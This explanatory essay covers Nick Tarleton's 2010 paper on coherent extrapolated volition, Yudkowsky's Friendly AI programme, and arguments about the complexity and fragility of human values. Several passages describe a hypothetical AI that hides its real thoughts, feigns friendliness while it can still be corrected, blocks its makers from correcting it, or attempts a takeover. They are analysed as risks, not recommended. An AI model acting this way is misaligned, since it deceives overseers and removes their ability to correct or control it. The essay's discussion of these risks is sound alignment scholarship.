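# Nick Tarleton on Coherent Extrapolated Volition, Friendly AI and the Specification of Human Values

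## Who Nick Tarleton is and what he wrote

Nick Tarleton wrote about the ethics of very capable machines around 2010. His best-known work, the paper *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2010), defends a proposal that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made in 2004. Yudkowsky's idea, CEV for short, was that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better, where those wishes agree. In 2009 Tarleton wrote two conference papers on related questions with Carl Shulman and Henrik Jonsson. The rest of his public writing is short comments on other people's posts, many of them on the linked websites Overcoming Bias and LessWrong.

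### The two forums and the institute

Overcoming Bias was a group blog about errors in human reasoning. The earliest posts listed on the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias* page date from 20 November 2006, when the economist Robin Hanson posted instructions for joining. Hal Finney and the philosopher Nick Bostrom contributed within a day. Hanson and Yudkowsky went on to write most of the posts. According to the Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* page, Yudkowsky and some other contributors moved in 2009 to LessWrong, a new community blog about human rationality. Yudkowsky's earlier posts and their comments moved too, so LessWrong threads from 2007 or 2008 first appeared on Overcoming Bias.

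Yudkowsky worked on AI at the Singularity Institute in San Francisco, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published the original account of CEV, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004). Tarleton later reused the title and added the subtitle *A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*. Yudkowsky opened the 2004 document by warning that he expected it to hold up only until late June of that year. He then added a note saying that a new insight had superseded it after two days, though the text was still close to right.

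In late 2008 he was still sending readers to it. A commenter called AGI Researcher complained about the lack of visible progress since 2004, and another reader asked what would count as visible progress, perhaps running code. So there was room for a new explanation, and Tarleton wrote his for the academic field of machine ethics, comparing CEV with other methods for building "artificial moral agents".

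His position at the institute is unclear. The best evidence is a testimonial in the recruiting post *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (SIAI is the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence). A participant recalls spending five weeks there one summer, partly on the website of the institute's Singularity Summit and partly on a forecasting project called the Uncertain Future, and mentions having "worked on papers with Carl Shulman and Nick Tarleton". These were presumably the conference papers of 2009. The testimonial places Tarleton among the people writing papers around the summer programme, but he could have been an employee, a visiting fellow or a volunteer. The catalogue entry for his 2010 paper gives San Francisco as the place of publication but lists no post for him.

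### The problem they were discussing

A machine far more capable than people will be good at reaching whatever goal it has. If that goal is slightly wrong, greater capability makes the result worse, because the machine achieves the wrong goal more fully.

Writers on the forums usually put this in terms of a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, which an agent then tries to make as high as possible. When the agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the score of each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adds up the results:

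expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action × score of the outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the score is the number of paperclips. One plan is certain to yield a million paperclips and leaves the nearby town standing. Another has an even chance of yielding ten million paperclips or none, and destroys the town either way. The first plan scores one million and the second averages five million, so the machine picks the second. Destroying the town doesn't lower the score, because the rule counts only paperclips. When people on the forums wrote that such a machine "wants" paperclips, they meant little more than that it chooses actions in this way.

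A paperclip maximizer's terminal value is paperclips, which it pursues for their own sake. Instrumental values are things an agent pursues only because they help it get something else. In an Econlib exchange (2016), one contributor lists the instrumental values such a machine would have: improving itself, perfecting its material technology, gaining control of resources, persuading its programmers that it was friendly, and hiding its real thoughts from them. It need not hate anyone, but people are made of atoms that could become paperclips, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips.

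The persuading and hiding make it hard to settle the matter by experiment. A machine with bad terminal values has an instrumental reason to behave like one with good terminal values for as long as its programmers can still correct it. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008), a bare list of his positions, Yudkowsky held that testing is not enough to guarantee that the programmers have got the intended values across, and that English sentences like "make people happy" cannot describe those values.

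*Magical Categories* criticises a suggestion to train simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then to hard-wire what they learned as the emotional values of more intelligent machines. A machine built that way would pursue whatever its recogniser scores as happy, which might not be happiness.

Yudkowsky wanted instead what he called Friendly AI, a very powerful AI whose goals are reliably good for people. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, he had framed the underlying question as whether creating a mind at or above the human level would benefit the world. The capital F marks a technical use, which even close readers misunderstood. In November 2008 Hanson used "unfriendly" for an innovation that lets one competitor severely dominate the others. Yudkowsky objected in a comment, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted with the original posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky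 AI-Foom Debate*. He wrote that he used the word for terminal values and final behaviours, and that a mind more powerful than any other could be quite Friendly, provided it did not go around killing people or telling them what to do. Hanson apologised and reworded his sentence.

The "foom" of the book's title is the idea that an AI able to improve itself would do so very fast. This idea explains why Yudkowsky thought the goal had to be right at the start. In his account, builders with shallow insight produce an AI that improves itself haphazardly, and its values may drift as it does. Eventually it becomes capable enough to guarantee that further changes will preserve its values, and from then on they are fixed, whatever they are. A Friendly AI would need such a guarantee from the beginning, one that could hold through a billion successive self-modifications. He thought the argument did not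 depend on extreme speed and would apply equally to a takeoff lasting two years or a week.

Hanson doubted that a small project could pull so far ahead. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding, and the team broke up without displacing much. Hanson concluded that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users, and he asked why a small team of AIs should be any different. Yudkowsky answered that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output turns back into an input, or into a change in its structure. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over and Engelbart had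 not.

If Hanson is right, many systems with different goals will share the future, and people have some chance of surviving a mistake in one of them. If Yudkowsky is right instead, a single group may get only one chance to choose the goal.

Tarleton had taken a side a year before that debate, in a comment on a different website. The writer Dale Carrico, a critic of futurist movements, had argued on his blog that social, cultural and political forces shape what becomes of a technology. Tarleton agreed that being able to do something does not mean anyone will do it. But he thought Carrico's argument, if he had understood it correctly, overlooked how far molecular nanotechnology (manufacture at the scale of molecules) and artificial general intelligence could empower small groups to reach radical goals on their own, "largely independent" of those forces. Carrico (2007) quoted the comment in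 *Still More on Superlativity* and answered that he probably disagreed decisively, depending on how much "largely" was supposed to cover. He did not believe that marginal subcultures could bring such outcomes about unilaterally.

Neither of them offered evidence in that exchange. But if Tarleton is right that a small group could build the decisive machine, the question in his 2010 paper is urgent, because everyone else has a stake in what that group tells the machine to do.

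### A dated list

These are the papers and comments that bear on the subject and that carry his name:

- 28 September 2007: the comment on small groups and powerful technology, which survives because Carrico quoted it under the words "Nick Tarleton writes".
- 1–2 October 2009: Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, on the extra difficulties that machines at or above the human level pose for machine ethics. It takes up pages 95–97 of the proceedings of the Fifth Asia-Pacific Computing and Philosophy Conference, held at the University of Tokyo.
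- 1–2 October 2009: Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Which consequentialism?*, on how widely theories that judge acts by their results differ from one another. It is in the same proceedings, on pages 23–25.
- 2010: *Coherent Extrapolated Volition: A Meta-Level Approach to Machine Ethics*, his only solo paper on the subject, on having a machine find out which goals people would want it to have on reflection.
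- 2020s: comments on LessWrong, mostly about language models and about the forum's own disputes.

Both conference papers are three pages long, so they can do little more than state a position and sketch the reasons for it. Each has three authors, and the published entries don't show who wrote what. Shulman had already joined the wider argument by writing guest posts for the 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky. A later article in LessWrong's wiki, *Moral divergence*, takes its topic from the paper on consequentialism and names all three authors. The 2010 paper is the best source for Tarleton's own considered view, while the conference papers present positions he was willing to sign.

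### What the comments can show

It is often impossible to tell who is speaking in the forum threads of 2007 to 2011. LessWrong's old page format printed a name and a time above every comment. *Eliezer_Yudkowsky comments on Open Thread* (2010), for instance, shows a comment by a user called komponisto at 3:25 a.m. on 20 February. But many stored copies of the threads have lost those names, so objections and replies run together as if one person had written them all. The 2013 book of the debate does not supply the missing names, because Hanson and Yudkowsky kept only the comments by the debate's own authors and pointed readers to the original web pages for the rest. A remark from those years can safely be attributed to Tarleton only where his name is still attached to it or where somebody answers him by name. The comment that Carrico quoted can be attributed to him on this basis, and it appeared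 on neither forum.

Even comments that are certainly Tarleton's need to be read carefully. Most of the recent LessWrong contributions collected on the page *All of Nick_Tarleton's Comments + Replies* criticize one claim in somebody else's post. For example, he objects to a table that gave language models IQ scores, because the label implies that a model with a score of 115 is comparable to a person with that IQ. He then corrects himself, noting that the claim was made by whoever created the table, not by the user who posted it. The user replies that he never meant the two were literally equivalent. A reader can learn little from this exchange about Tarleton's general opinion of language models, beyond his remark that their abilities have a different shape from a person's.

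Some comments could lead a reader to attribute other people's views to Tarleton. In one, he asks the LessWrong user Cole Wyeth about reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. He adds in brackets his guess that Wyeth thinks nobody knows how to make such training work well outside a narrow class of tasks, and that nobody will easily find out. Wyeth confirms this, but taken out of the thread, the bracketed sentence reads like Tarleton's own forecast. Directly above it, Tarleton quotes the other side of the discussion saying that supervised learning is much easier than reinforcement learning. In a copy that has lost its formatting, the quotation also looks like his own words.

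In the comment closest to the subject of his papers, which is one sentence long, Tarleton writes that another writer's phrasing conflates "valuing doing X oneself" with "valuing that X exist", though he doesn't think this much affects the other writer's argument. The distinction matters when deciding what a machine should aim at, because a person who values raising children may not be content with a world in which machines raise them well. Tarleton does not say which kind of valuing an AI should serve.

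## Why human values are hard to write into a machine

The most direct way to build a Friendly AI would be to write down what is good and have the machine maximize it. Yudkowsky expected this to fail because, he argued, no short rule captures what people care about (complexity of value), and leaving out even one important value could make an optimized future worthless (fragility of value). In conference papers from 2009, Tarleton and his coauthors added that people who agree on a rule, such as "maximize the good", can still disagree about what a machine following it should do.

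### Complexity

In *Fake Utility Functions* (2007), Yudkowsky complained that he kept meeting people who thought they had found the one simple utility function that a superintelligence needs. He took some of the blame because, years earlier, he had used the word "supergoal" for what an AI steers towards. He meant only the goal from which its other goals derive, but some readers had gone looking for the greatest goal of all.

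Tarleton pointed out that a utility function can have any number of terms, and that human values seem to need many. He drew his evidence from evolutionary psychology. A mother does not derive her love for her daughter from some broader aim, and a child's love for a parent does not derive from a parent's love for a child. Natural selection favoured whatever spread genes, but it left people with "a thousand shards of desire" instead of one wish to spread their genes. He thought human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, which means that even the shortest program that reproduces them is long. He compared fitting them into a simple function to compressing a large computer file into ten bits.

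The genome limits how complex the inherited part of human values can be. It has about three billion letters, or some 750 megabytes at two bits each, though culture and experience add more information. Large language models are much bigger than that, so a present-day system may well have room to represent human values, though it would not necessarily act on them.

Yudkowsky also offered a test for a fake principle, which is whether its advocate defends it by consequences that people already value for other reasons. Suppose someone proposes that the machine should maximize complexity. Asked about mothers' love for their children, the advocate answers that family relationships are complex, so the machine will encourage them. But a machine that really maximized complexity would look for something more complex than family relationships. And if complexity were what mattered, love would be good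 only because it added complexity, and a simpler kind of love would be worth less. The advocate instead recommends complexity because it will lead to love, and so must have valued love already.

The test can expose a bad argument, but it doesn't show that the principle is false. A hedonist who really thinks that love matters only for the pleasure it brings would pass. Philosophers also check principles against their judgements about particular cases, much as scientists check theories against data, and they can do this honestly. One reader of the post recommended trying to compress one's morality into a few stated values, and often found that where the short version differed from the full one, the full one needed changing. If many people would do the same on reflection, their considered values could be simpler than their current values, which are the ones Yudkowsky's evidence concerns.

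The definition in *Complexity of value* is narrower than the slogan suggests, because it concerns an AI that must be complete when its builders finish, without learning anything more from people. Such an AI would need a large amount of information about what to prefer. A short instruction could still work if it told the AI to learn the rest from people, as CEV does.

### Fragility

Yudkowsky made the stronger claim in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it reliably inherit the detail of human morals and "metamorals" (roughly, the standards by which people revise their morals). He had no objection to strange beings with pleasures he couldn't understand, but he thought a future cut off from human values would probably not contain them, and would be dull.

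Yudkowsky's main example is boredom. A machine with nearly every human value except the wish not to do the same thing over and over might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. Another machine might be programmed with the feelings people enjoy but not with the requirement that they be about something real, so it would feel as if it were making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. A third might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky said he did not know whether this was possible. In the earlier post he used the machines in Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands", which give people everything except control over their own lives.

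The case for the fragility of human values depends on how they combine, not just on how complex they are. Suppose that a hundred values matter equally and their scores add up. A machine that lacks one of them can still reach about 99 per cent of the best possible total. If the scores of the same hundred values multiply instead, a zero on the missing one makes the whole product zero. Simple things can also be fragile, as when one wrong digit makes a four-digit door code useless. Boredom is a good example for Yudkowsky because endless repetition seems to spoil whatever it repeats. He held that there is more than one value whose omission would be fatal, but not that every omission would be.

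Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence would not see the repetition as a mistake, because its own utility function rates the repeated experience highest. The standard that condemns repetition exists in human brains. Others might expect any successful mind to dislike repetition, since trying new things is useful, but Yudkowsky answered that it is useful only up to a point. A diner with a thousand nights in a strange town does well to try many restaurants at first and then, if good food is all that matters, to eat at the best one every night. People would get sick of this, but he thought most possible maximizers would not.

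He didn't think adding good things to the list until it looked complete would solve the problem. *What I Think, If Not Why* rules out an AI that values a collection of the programmers' favourite ideas, whether libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. But he never set out the whole case for fragility in the essay. He estimated that it rested on three quarters of what he had written for Overcoming Bias, and he asked readers to take those arguments as given. The examples make the danger easy to imagine, but they don't show how many values are like boredom.

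### What "maximize the good" leaves open

Academic machine ethics mostly considered weaker machines. In *Machine ethics and superintelligence*, Shulman and colleagues identified the assumptions that made the field's task easier: the machines would have more autonomy than existing ones but less than a person, engineers would develop them in small steps, and they would operate within human society. Under those conditions people can recover from mistakes. If a care robot is too slow to call a doctor, its owner can overrule it and its maker can fix the next version. The paper accepted the assumptions for the near future, but said that they need not hold for machines at or above the human level. A machine that can outplan both its owner and its maker may prevent them from correcting it.

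Yampolskiy and Fox (2014), in *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence*, later challenged researchers to build systems with human-friendly values that they "provably retain, even under recursive self-improvement". Yudkowsky wanted much the same guarantee for a Friendly AI, but such a guarantee would preserve badly chosen values just as well.

Some researchers had suggested consequentialism, the family of theories that judge acts by their results, as the organizing principle for artificial moral agents. In *Which consequentialism?*, Shulman and colleagues replied that these theories have many "free variables" on which people's intuitions conflict. LessWrong's article on the paper gives examples. Utilitarians who count pleasure and pain disagree about how much each experience is worth. Those who count satisfied preferences disagree about what a preference is, and whether it has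 to come true or the experience of satisfaction is enough. All of them need a way to compare different people's welfare and combine the results, for instance by adding or averaging.

The choice between adding and averaging can reverse a decision:

| | People | Welfare of each | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small population | 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Large population | 100 | 2 | 200 | 2 |

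Classic utilitarians would choose the large population because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they count the total good for everyone minus the total bad. Utilitarians who divide that total by the number of people would choose the small one. The two rules always agree when the number of people is fixed, because dividing every total by the same number does not change their order. Two utilitarians could therefore work together for years on hospitals and pensions without noticing that they disagreed. The difference would matter immediately for a machine able to decide how many people will exist.

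Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton thought that machines built on rival moral theories would not necessarily behave alike, even though people who hold those theories tend to recommend similar actions. As they read the psychology, people reach moral decisions mostly by unconscious intuition and find their reasons afterwards, so the agreement comes from shared intuitions, which a machine given only the theory would lack. Suppose nine people have welfare 10 and a tenth has welfare 1. The average is 9.1, and painlessly killing the tenth person raises it to 10. A human who believes in maximizing average welfare will recoil and look for an amendment to the theory, but a machine that only maximizes the average has no reason to do so.

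The argument needs only a weaker claim about psychology than the one they made, namely that intuition sometimes stops people from doing what their theory recommends.

Even a recent text written for a machine leaves much of this for somebody to decide. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution, or statement of principles, for a "consequentialist agent". Under it, the right act is the one with the best results, but what counts as best depends on "a specified theory of value" and on whose interests are included. The constitution also permits versions in which doing enough good suffices, and versions that replace right and wrong with degrees.

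The 2009 paper argued against writing an explicit theory into the machine, largely because philosophers are unlikely to agree on one through debate alone. It also raised the concern that a machine learning values from examples might generalize from them in the wrong way. For example, three dots, each black or white, can form 8 pictures, and there are 256 ways to sort those pictures into "happy" and "not happy". After a teacher labels four of the pictures, 16 ways of sorting still fit. *Magical Categories* considers much larger pictures, with 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways of sorting them. No realistic number of examples could single out one way, so the result depends on the learner's built-in tendency to prefer some ways of sorting to others.

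Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton recommended that researchers draw on moral psychology, neuroscience and experimental philosophy, but findings from these fields would still have to be turned into instructions a machine could follow.

### Tarleton on food and evolved desires

Tarleton touched on complexity again in a LessWrong comment in late 2025. Another user had written that people's tastes change as they learn things, such as how safe it is to eat raw pork in Germany or how much sugar their body needs at the moment. Tarleton called the point important and wrote that the usual talk of evolved preferences does not nearly enough recognize the cognitive component of food preferences.

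He added that this was tangential to the original argument about alignment failure, which requires only that preferences be "godshatter-like enough". It seemed obvious to him that they are. "Godshatter" is Yudkowsky's word for the many separate desires that evolution gave humans, although natural selection in effect favours only the spread of genes. So in 2025 Tarleton accepted something close to complexity of value, but he didn't argue for it there or mention fragility.

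His point about food is one reason preferences are hard to infer from behaviour. Someone who turns down ice cream may dislike it, or may like it but avoid it because of a belief about sugar. If the belief is false, correcting it could change the choice. Tarleton didn't connect this with CEV in the comment, but a procedure for working out what people would want if they knew more has to separate their tastes from their beliefs.

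### Objections

Some readers of *Fake Utility Functions* wondered why a machine would need a full account of human values when it could ask people what they want. One compared it to an employee who has only a rough idea of what the boss wants and checks before doing anything doubtful. Another proposed a machine whose terminal value is to interpret instructions correctly, which would give it an instrumental reason to find and resolve ambiguities and let it learn about morality as needed. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier question of this kind that verbal instructions would hardly make a powerful AI safe if it did not already know what people wanted. Another commenter gave the example of telling a machine to get grandma out of a burning house. A machine that understood only the words might use a lethal ejector seat. To do better, it would have to model what the speaker had in mind and also care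 about it, since a machine can understand a wish without having any motive to grant it.

The proposal withstands some of these objections. A machine that aimed at correct interpretation would have good reason to model the speaker, and it would not need to be given all of morality in advance. But it would ask questions only when it noticed a doubt, and the most dangerous plans are the ones it wrongly judges acceptable. It must also aim for honest answers, because a clever enough machine could phrase its questions to get a convenient yes. Builders would still have to specify these requirements correctly, though that may be easier than specifying everything people value.

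Robin Hanson told Yudkowsky in a comment that he had read and considered all of his posts and still disagreed with his main conclusion, that value is fragile. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values, or whether such values became unlikely only at the next stage. It's a good question, because nobody steered evolution towards human values, and if an unguided process produced something worthwhile once, it might do so again. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks fortunate to people because they judge it by the values it gave them. This explains the appearance of luck, but it leaves open how much of what people value would appear in minds with a different origin.

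Another commenter thought a badly chosen goal would produce a dull universe only if one agent gained and kept an overwhelming advantage. This condition relates to Hanson's dispute with Yudkowsky over whether a single project could get that far ahead.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith later tried to state the fragility claim more exactly. In his version, if two agents' values differ slightly even after each has reflected on them, a future optimized very hard for one agent's values will by default be worth little to the other. He pointed out that this is not true of every pair. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be fully satisfied by a paperclip maximizer's future, and people who care mainly about preventing suffering have little to fear from a universe of paperclips. A machine with even a little concern for what others value might also set aside enough resources to satisfy them,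 if their wants are modest.

He also suspected that the paperclip example makes the claim look stronger than it is, because paperclips are so far from anything people want. A machine with a slightly odd idea of helpfulness or honesty is a harder case. In ordinary circumstances similar values lead to similar acts, as maximizing total welfare and maximizing average welfare do when the population is fixed, and they may lead to different acts only under extreme optimization.

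A short calculation shows what sort of error is dangerous. Let V be the true value of an outcome and P the machine's score for it, and suppose that the two never differ by more than e. Call the truly best outcome b and the machine's choice m. Then:

V(m) ≥ P(m) − e ≥ P(b) − e ≥ V(b) − 2e

The middle step holds because the machine chose m for its high score. If the best future is worth 100 and e is 1, the machine's choice is worth at least 98, however hard it optimizes. A score that is slightly wrong everywhere therefore does little harm. A score that is nearly right in familiar cases but very wrong somewhere else is dangerous. For example, a strong optimizer will find an endlessly repeated experience, which scores near the top on P but close to zero on V.

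Carlsmith also noted that fragility mostly concerns how bad the future would be after a machine had taken over, and has less bearing on whether it would try. But where a takeover would be difficult and risky, fragility can give a machine more reason to attempt one, because a machine with slightly different values may expect a future run by people to be worth little by its own standards. Credible promises to share power might reduce that incentive. He did not try to settle how often the fragility claim is true, and wanted more rigorous work on it.

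## How coherent extrapolated volition works and Tarleton's case for it

Builders who cannot write down what people value might still give a machine a method for finding out, such as CEV. In 2004 Yudkowsky described what CEV should achieve, but not how to program it. He thought any attempt to write it as an ordinary computer program would fail, and expected builders to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

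### The diamond and the two boxes

In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but a friend knows the diamond is in box B. If the friend hands over box A, Fred gets what he asked for and is disappointed. Yudkowsky called Fred's choice of box A his "decision" and the sense in which he wants box B his "volition". To find Fred's volition, the friend considers which box Fred would choose if he knew where the diamond was but was otherwise unchanged.

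Knowing what someone would want doesn't settle what to do for them. The friend could tell Fred, open both boxes in front of him, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose wrongly so that he takes more care next time. If the friend moves the diamond, Fred gets it but goes on thinking that he guessed well.

Yudkowsky then made the question harder. Suppose Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and the friend wants to know what code he would choose for a Friendly AI. Fred would need years of education before he could answer, and he might write quite different programs depending on how those years went. Yudkowsky used three terms for the difficulties with such a prediction:

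- Spread is unpredictability. Someone might have a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on things that nobody can know or compute.
- Muddle is self-contradiction. Someone might not want a banana if he got one, but complain if he didn't.
- Distance measures how hard it would be to explain the volition to the person as he is now. At a short distance he would readily agree. At a medium distance he would need a long education, after which it would seem obvious. At a long distance he would find it incomprehensible.

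Yudkowsky called these measures ad hoc and expected to replace them. He thought friends should extrapolate a person's wishes only a short distance, though he was willing to let an AI go further. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, his friends should accept his decision, because people predict one another badly and are too ready to interfere for someone else's good.

### What extrapolation changes

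The AI would start with a model of each person's current mind, which might be a complete readout of the brain or something much rougher. It would then predict what people would want under four conditions.

The diamond example illustrates the first condition, that people "knew more". The second, that they "thought faster", also covers thinking better. A person who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a simpler way after another week's thought. Under the fourth condition, that people "had grown up farther together", the AI also predicts how they would influence one another, because people don't develop their views in isolation.

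Under the third condition, people are more like the people they wish they were. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill a man called Steve and says his reason is that Steve hurts others. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he simply hates Steve. But Fred also believes hatred is never a reason to kill, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That desire would grow stronger over the years. With less hatred, he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky left the killing out of Fred's volition.

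This case differs from the diamond case because Fred may have every fact about Steve right. The AI has to choose between two parts of Fred, and it chooses the part he would endorse. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to check whether Fred would want a desire included before working out what his volition implies.

Such questions can become circular, as when someone defines wisdom as whatever they would call wisdom if they were wiser. Yudkowsky proposed to avoid this by asking how a person would define wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then asking the same question of the wiser person who results, while keeping track of the growing distance from the original person.

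### Agreement, conflict and doubt

After predicting individual wishes, the AI looks for coherence, which Yudkowsky defined as strong agreement among many people whose wishes are clear and predictable, without strong disagreement from others.

An invented example shows how the result can differ from a vote. Ana, Ben and Carla share a well. Ana and Ben want to keep it open because they believe the water is clean, while Carla wants to close it. In fact the water contains arsenic, which none of them wants to drink or give to anyone else. They would vote two to one to keep the well open, but all three would want it closed if they knew about the arsenic. Suppose instead that Ben sells food to people queuing at the well and cares more about his income than about their health. Correcting his belief doesn't change his wish, so the AI has to weigh it against the others' wishes, unless Ben would give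 it up if he were the person he wishes to be.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to consider how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people share them. A weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent of people might lose to a strong, clear one among 10 per cent. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but would probably justify stopping them from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

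When the future depends on choices people have yet to make, the AI should leave their options open. If there is too much spread and muddle, it should not guess. An early version would set the problem aside and call a programmer, suspend itself, or shut down in a controlled way. But it would not need perfect predictions. Yudkowsky thought it might be enough to be 99 per cent confident that between 78 and 82 per cent of people would agree on a proposal. He also saw that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person might itself be a person, and that avoiding such simulations might bias the predictions.

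Yudkowsky intended CEV as a temporary "initial dynamic", a procedure for finding out what people would want to replace it with, such as another AI or a constitution. While writing the CEV document, he came to doubt that his rules for weighing wishes belonged in the initial dynamic, because they might make the procedure too hard to replace. He also considered a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no, but had not decided whether the design needed one.

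### Tarleton's argument

Tarleton considers what goals to give machines with at least human-level intelligence. In the abstract of his 2010 paper, he rejects programming in a specific normative theory (a theory of what makes acts right or wrong) because of its "numerous philosophical and immediate ethical difficulties". He instead proposes building a system to discover what goals people would, on reflection, want the machines to have.

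The philosophical difficulties presumably include those he and his coauthors had raised a year earlier, namely that philosophers don't agree on a theory and even consequentialists disagree with one another. The phrase "immediate ethical" is less clear, but it may refer to the programmers imposing their own morality on everyone else. Yudkowsky had objected to this in 2004 because he thought programmers deserved no larger vote than other people, and that if he wrote down ten inalienable rights he would get at least three wrong. He also wanted to leave room for moral growth, since people may one day see some common practice of today as they now see slavery.

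An object-level approach gives the machine its goals directly, while a meta-level approach gives it a procedure for finding them. "Maximize pleasure" is an object-level instruction. A machine with the meta-level instruction "find out which goals people would want you to have, and adopt them" might also end up maximizing pleasure, if people would choose that. An unnamed commenter on the LessWrong post *Against utilitarianism* understood CEV as a meta-level approach that consults hypothetical versions of oneself "to figure out what ethical theory to use".

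CEV can also avoid a dispute over how to define a person's good. An ideal advisor theory defines it as what a fully informed version of that person would want. CEV's defenders need only claim that consulting such versions is a useful way to find out what to do. An objection to the definition therefore doesn't necessarily defeat the method, though it may give reasons to doubt that the method works well. A commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* drew much the same distinction between definition and method.

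The same post quotes Tarleton explaining that the intention is for "our volition [to] be extrapolated once and acted on". He adds that the first extrapolation could produce an object-level goal system for a superintelligent machine. Yudkowsky had also imagined keeping CEV running for a time, to give humanity room to grow up. A single extrapolation would be simpler, but a mistake in it could last unless the resulting goals included repeating the extrapolation.

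### Top-down and bottom-up machines

Tarleton compares CEV with other methods for building artificial moral agents, which his abstract credits to "Wallach & Collin 2007", probably a slip for Wendell Wallach and the philosopher Colin Allen. He may well have meant a paper by Wallach, Allen and Iva Smit on "bottom-up and top-down approaches" to machine morality, which Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm cite in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), written for Yudkowsky's institute. The paper appeared in a 2008 journal issue, but its DOI includes the number for 2007.

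In a top-down design, the builders start from a moral theory and try to turn it into a procedure for judging actions. Philosophy Now's *The Challenge of Moral Machines* lists utilitarianism, Kant's categorical imperative and Isaac Asimov's laws for robots as candidates. In a bottom-up design, the machine learns from cases or experience. Allen favoured a mixture. In *Ethical and legal aspects of unmanned systems* (2010), he describes moral agents as considering duties, consequences and dispositions without treating any of them as decisive on its own. They often have to act before they can think everything through, so they return to the hard questions afterwards and try to do better next time. He thought machines this sophisticated were a long way off.

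CEV combines the two approaches differently. The builders choose the procedure from the top down, and the content comes from people. It differs from Allen's mixture mainly in when mistakes are corrected. His agent learns from its mistakes after making them, which works if the mistakes are survivable. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to predict people's regret and avoid causing it: "If we predictably scream later, the rules change now."

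But CEV still has the main weakness of learning from examples. Muehlhauser and Helm illustrate it with a story, perhaps apocryphal, about an army that trained a neural network to spot tanks in a forest. The pictures with tanks came from a sunny day and those without from a cloudy one, so the network learned to detect shadows. If builders have to teach an AI what "would want on reflection" means, it could learn the wrong idea in the same way. Even if it then extrapolated carefully, it would be extrapolating something other than people's volition.

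The 2004 document already contained the core proposal and its "initial dynamic", and Tarleton credits the solution to Yudkowsky. His contribution was to argue for it within academic machine ethics. In 2004 Yudkowsky had mostly mocked rival plans as "Four Great Moral Principles", while Tarleton compared CEV with methods that other researchers had proposed. He also set out "underspecified and uncertain areas for further research". Yudkowsky had left many problems open. For example, he had given no formula for coherence and had not worked out how to predict people without creating them.

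### Whether the meta-level avoids moral choices

Yudkowsky admitted that it doesn't avoid all of them. "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision," he wrote. Another is how to weigh people's wishes. If 10 per cent of people are to outweigh 60 per cent, each person in the minority must count for more than six times as much as each person in the majority. Yudkowsky gave no figure, but a programmer who chose seven instead of five would change the winner from the majority to the minority. He also wanted a wish to count for more when it rested on a settled philosophy, which would favour people who are sure of their views over those who have doubts.

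Yudkowsky discussed another such choice with a reader, Christian Rovner, who worried that CEV might coerce individuals. Yudkowsky answered that if libertarianism was correct, he was wrong to design a procedure that allowed coercion. He still preferred a collective procedure, because people could later use it to set up an individual one, but could not use an individual procedure to set up a collective one. This is a sensible argument for keeping options open, but it won't satisfy a libertarian who thinks even temporary coercion is wrong.

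A defender can reply that the programmers' choices need not last, because people's extrapolated wishes can replace the initial procedure. Whether this works depends on what that procedure is. Suppose 60 per cent of people would want a simple majority to decide any change of rules, and 40 per cent would want a 70 per cent threshold. If the programmers start with simple majority, the threshold gets 40 per cent and fails. If they start with the threshold, simple majority gets 60 per cent and also fails. Either way the starting rule stays in place, so the programmers have made the choice. Yudkowsky recognised that different starting points might lead to different stable results. He said he could accept this as long as each was a good place to live, but somebody would have to judge what counts as good.

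CEV also involves a position in metaethics, the study of what moral words mean and what, if anything, makes moral claims true. Some people believe that certain things are wrong whatever anyone would think of them. Yudkowsky replied that if an argument for such a truth would convince every open-minded person, it would convince their extrapolated selves too. If there are moral truths that people's extrapolated selves would not accept, CEV would miss them.

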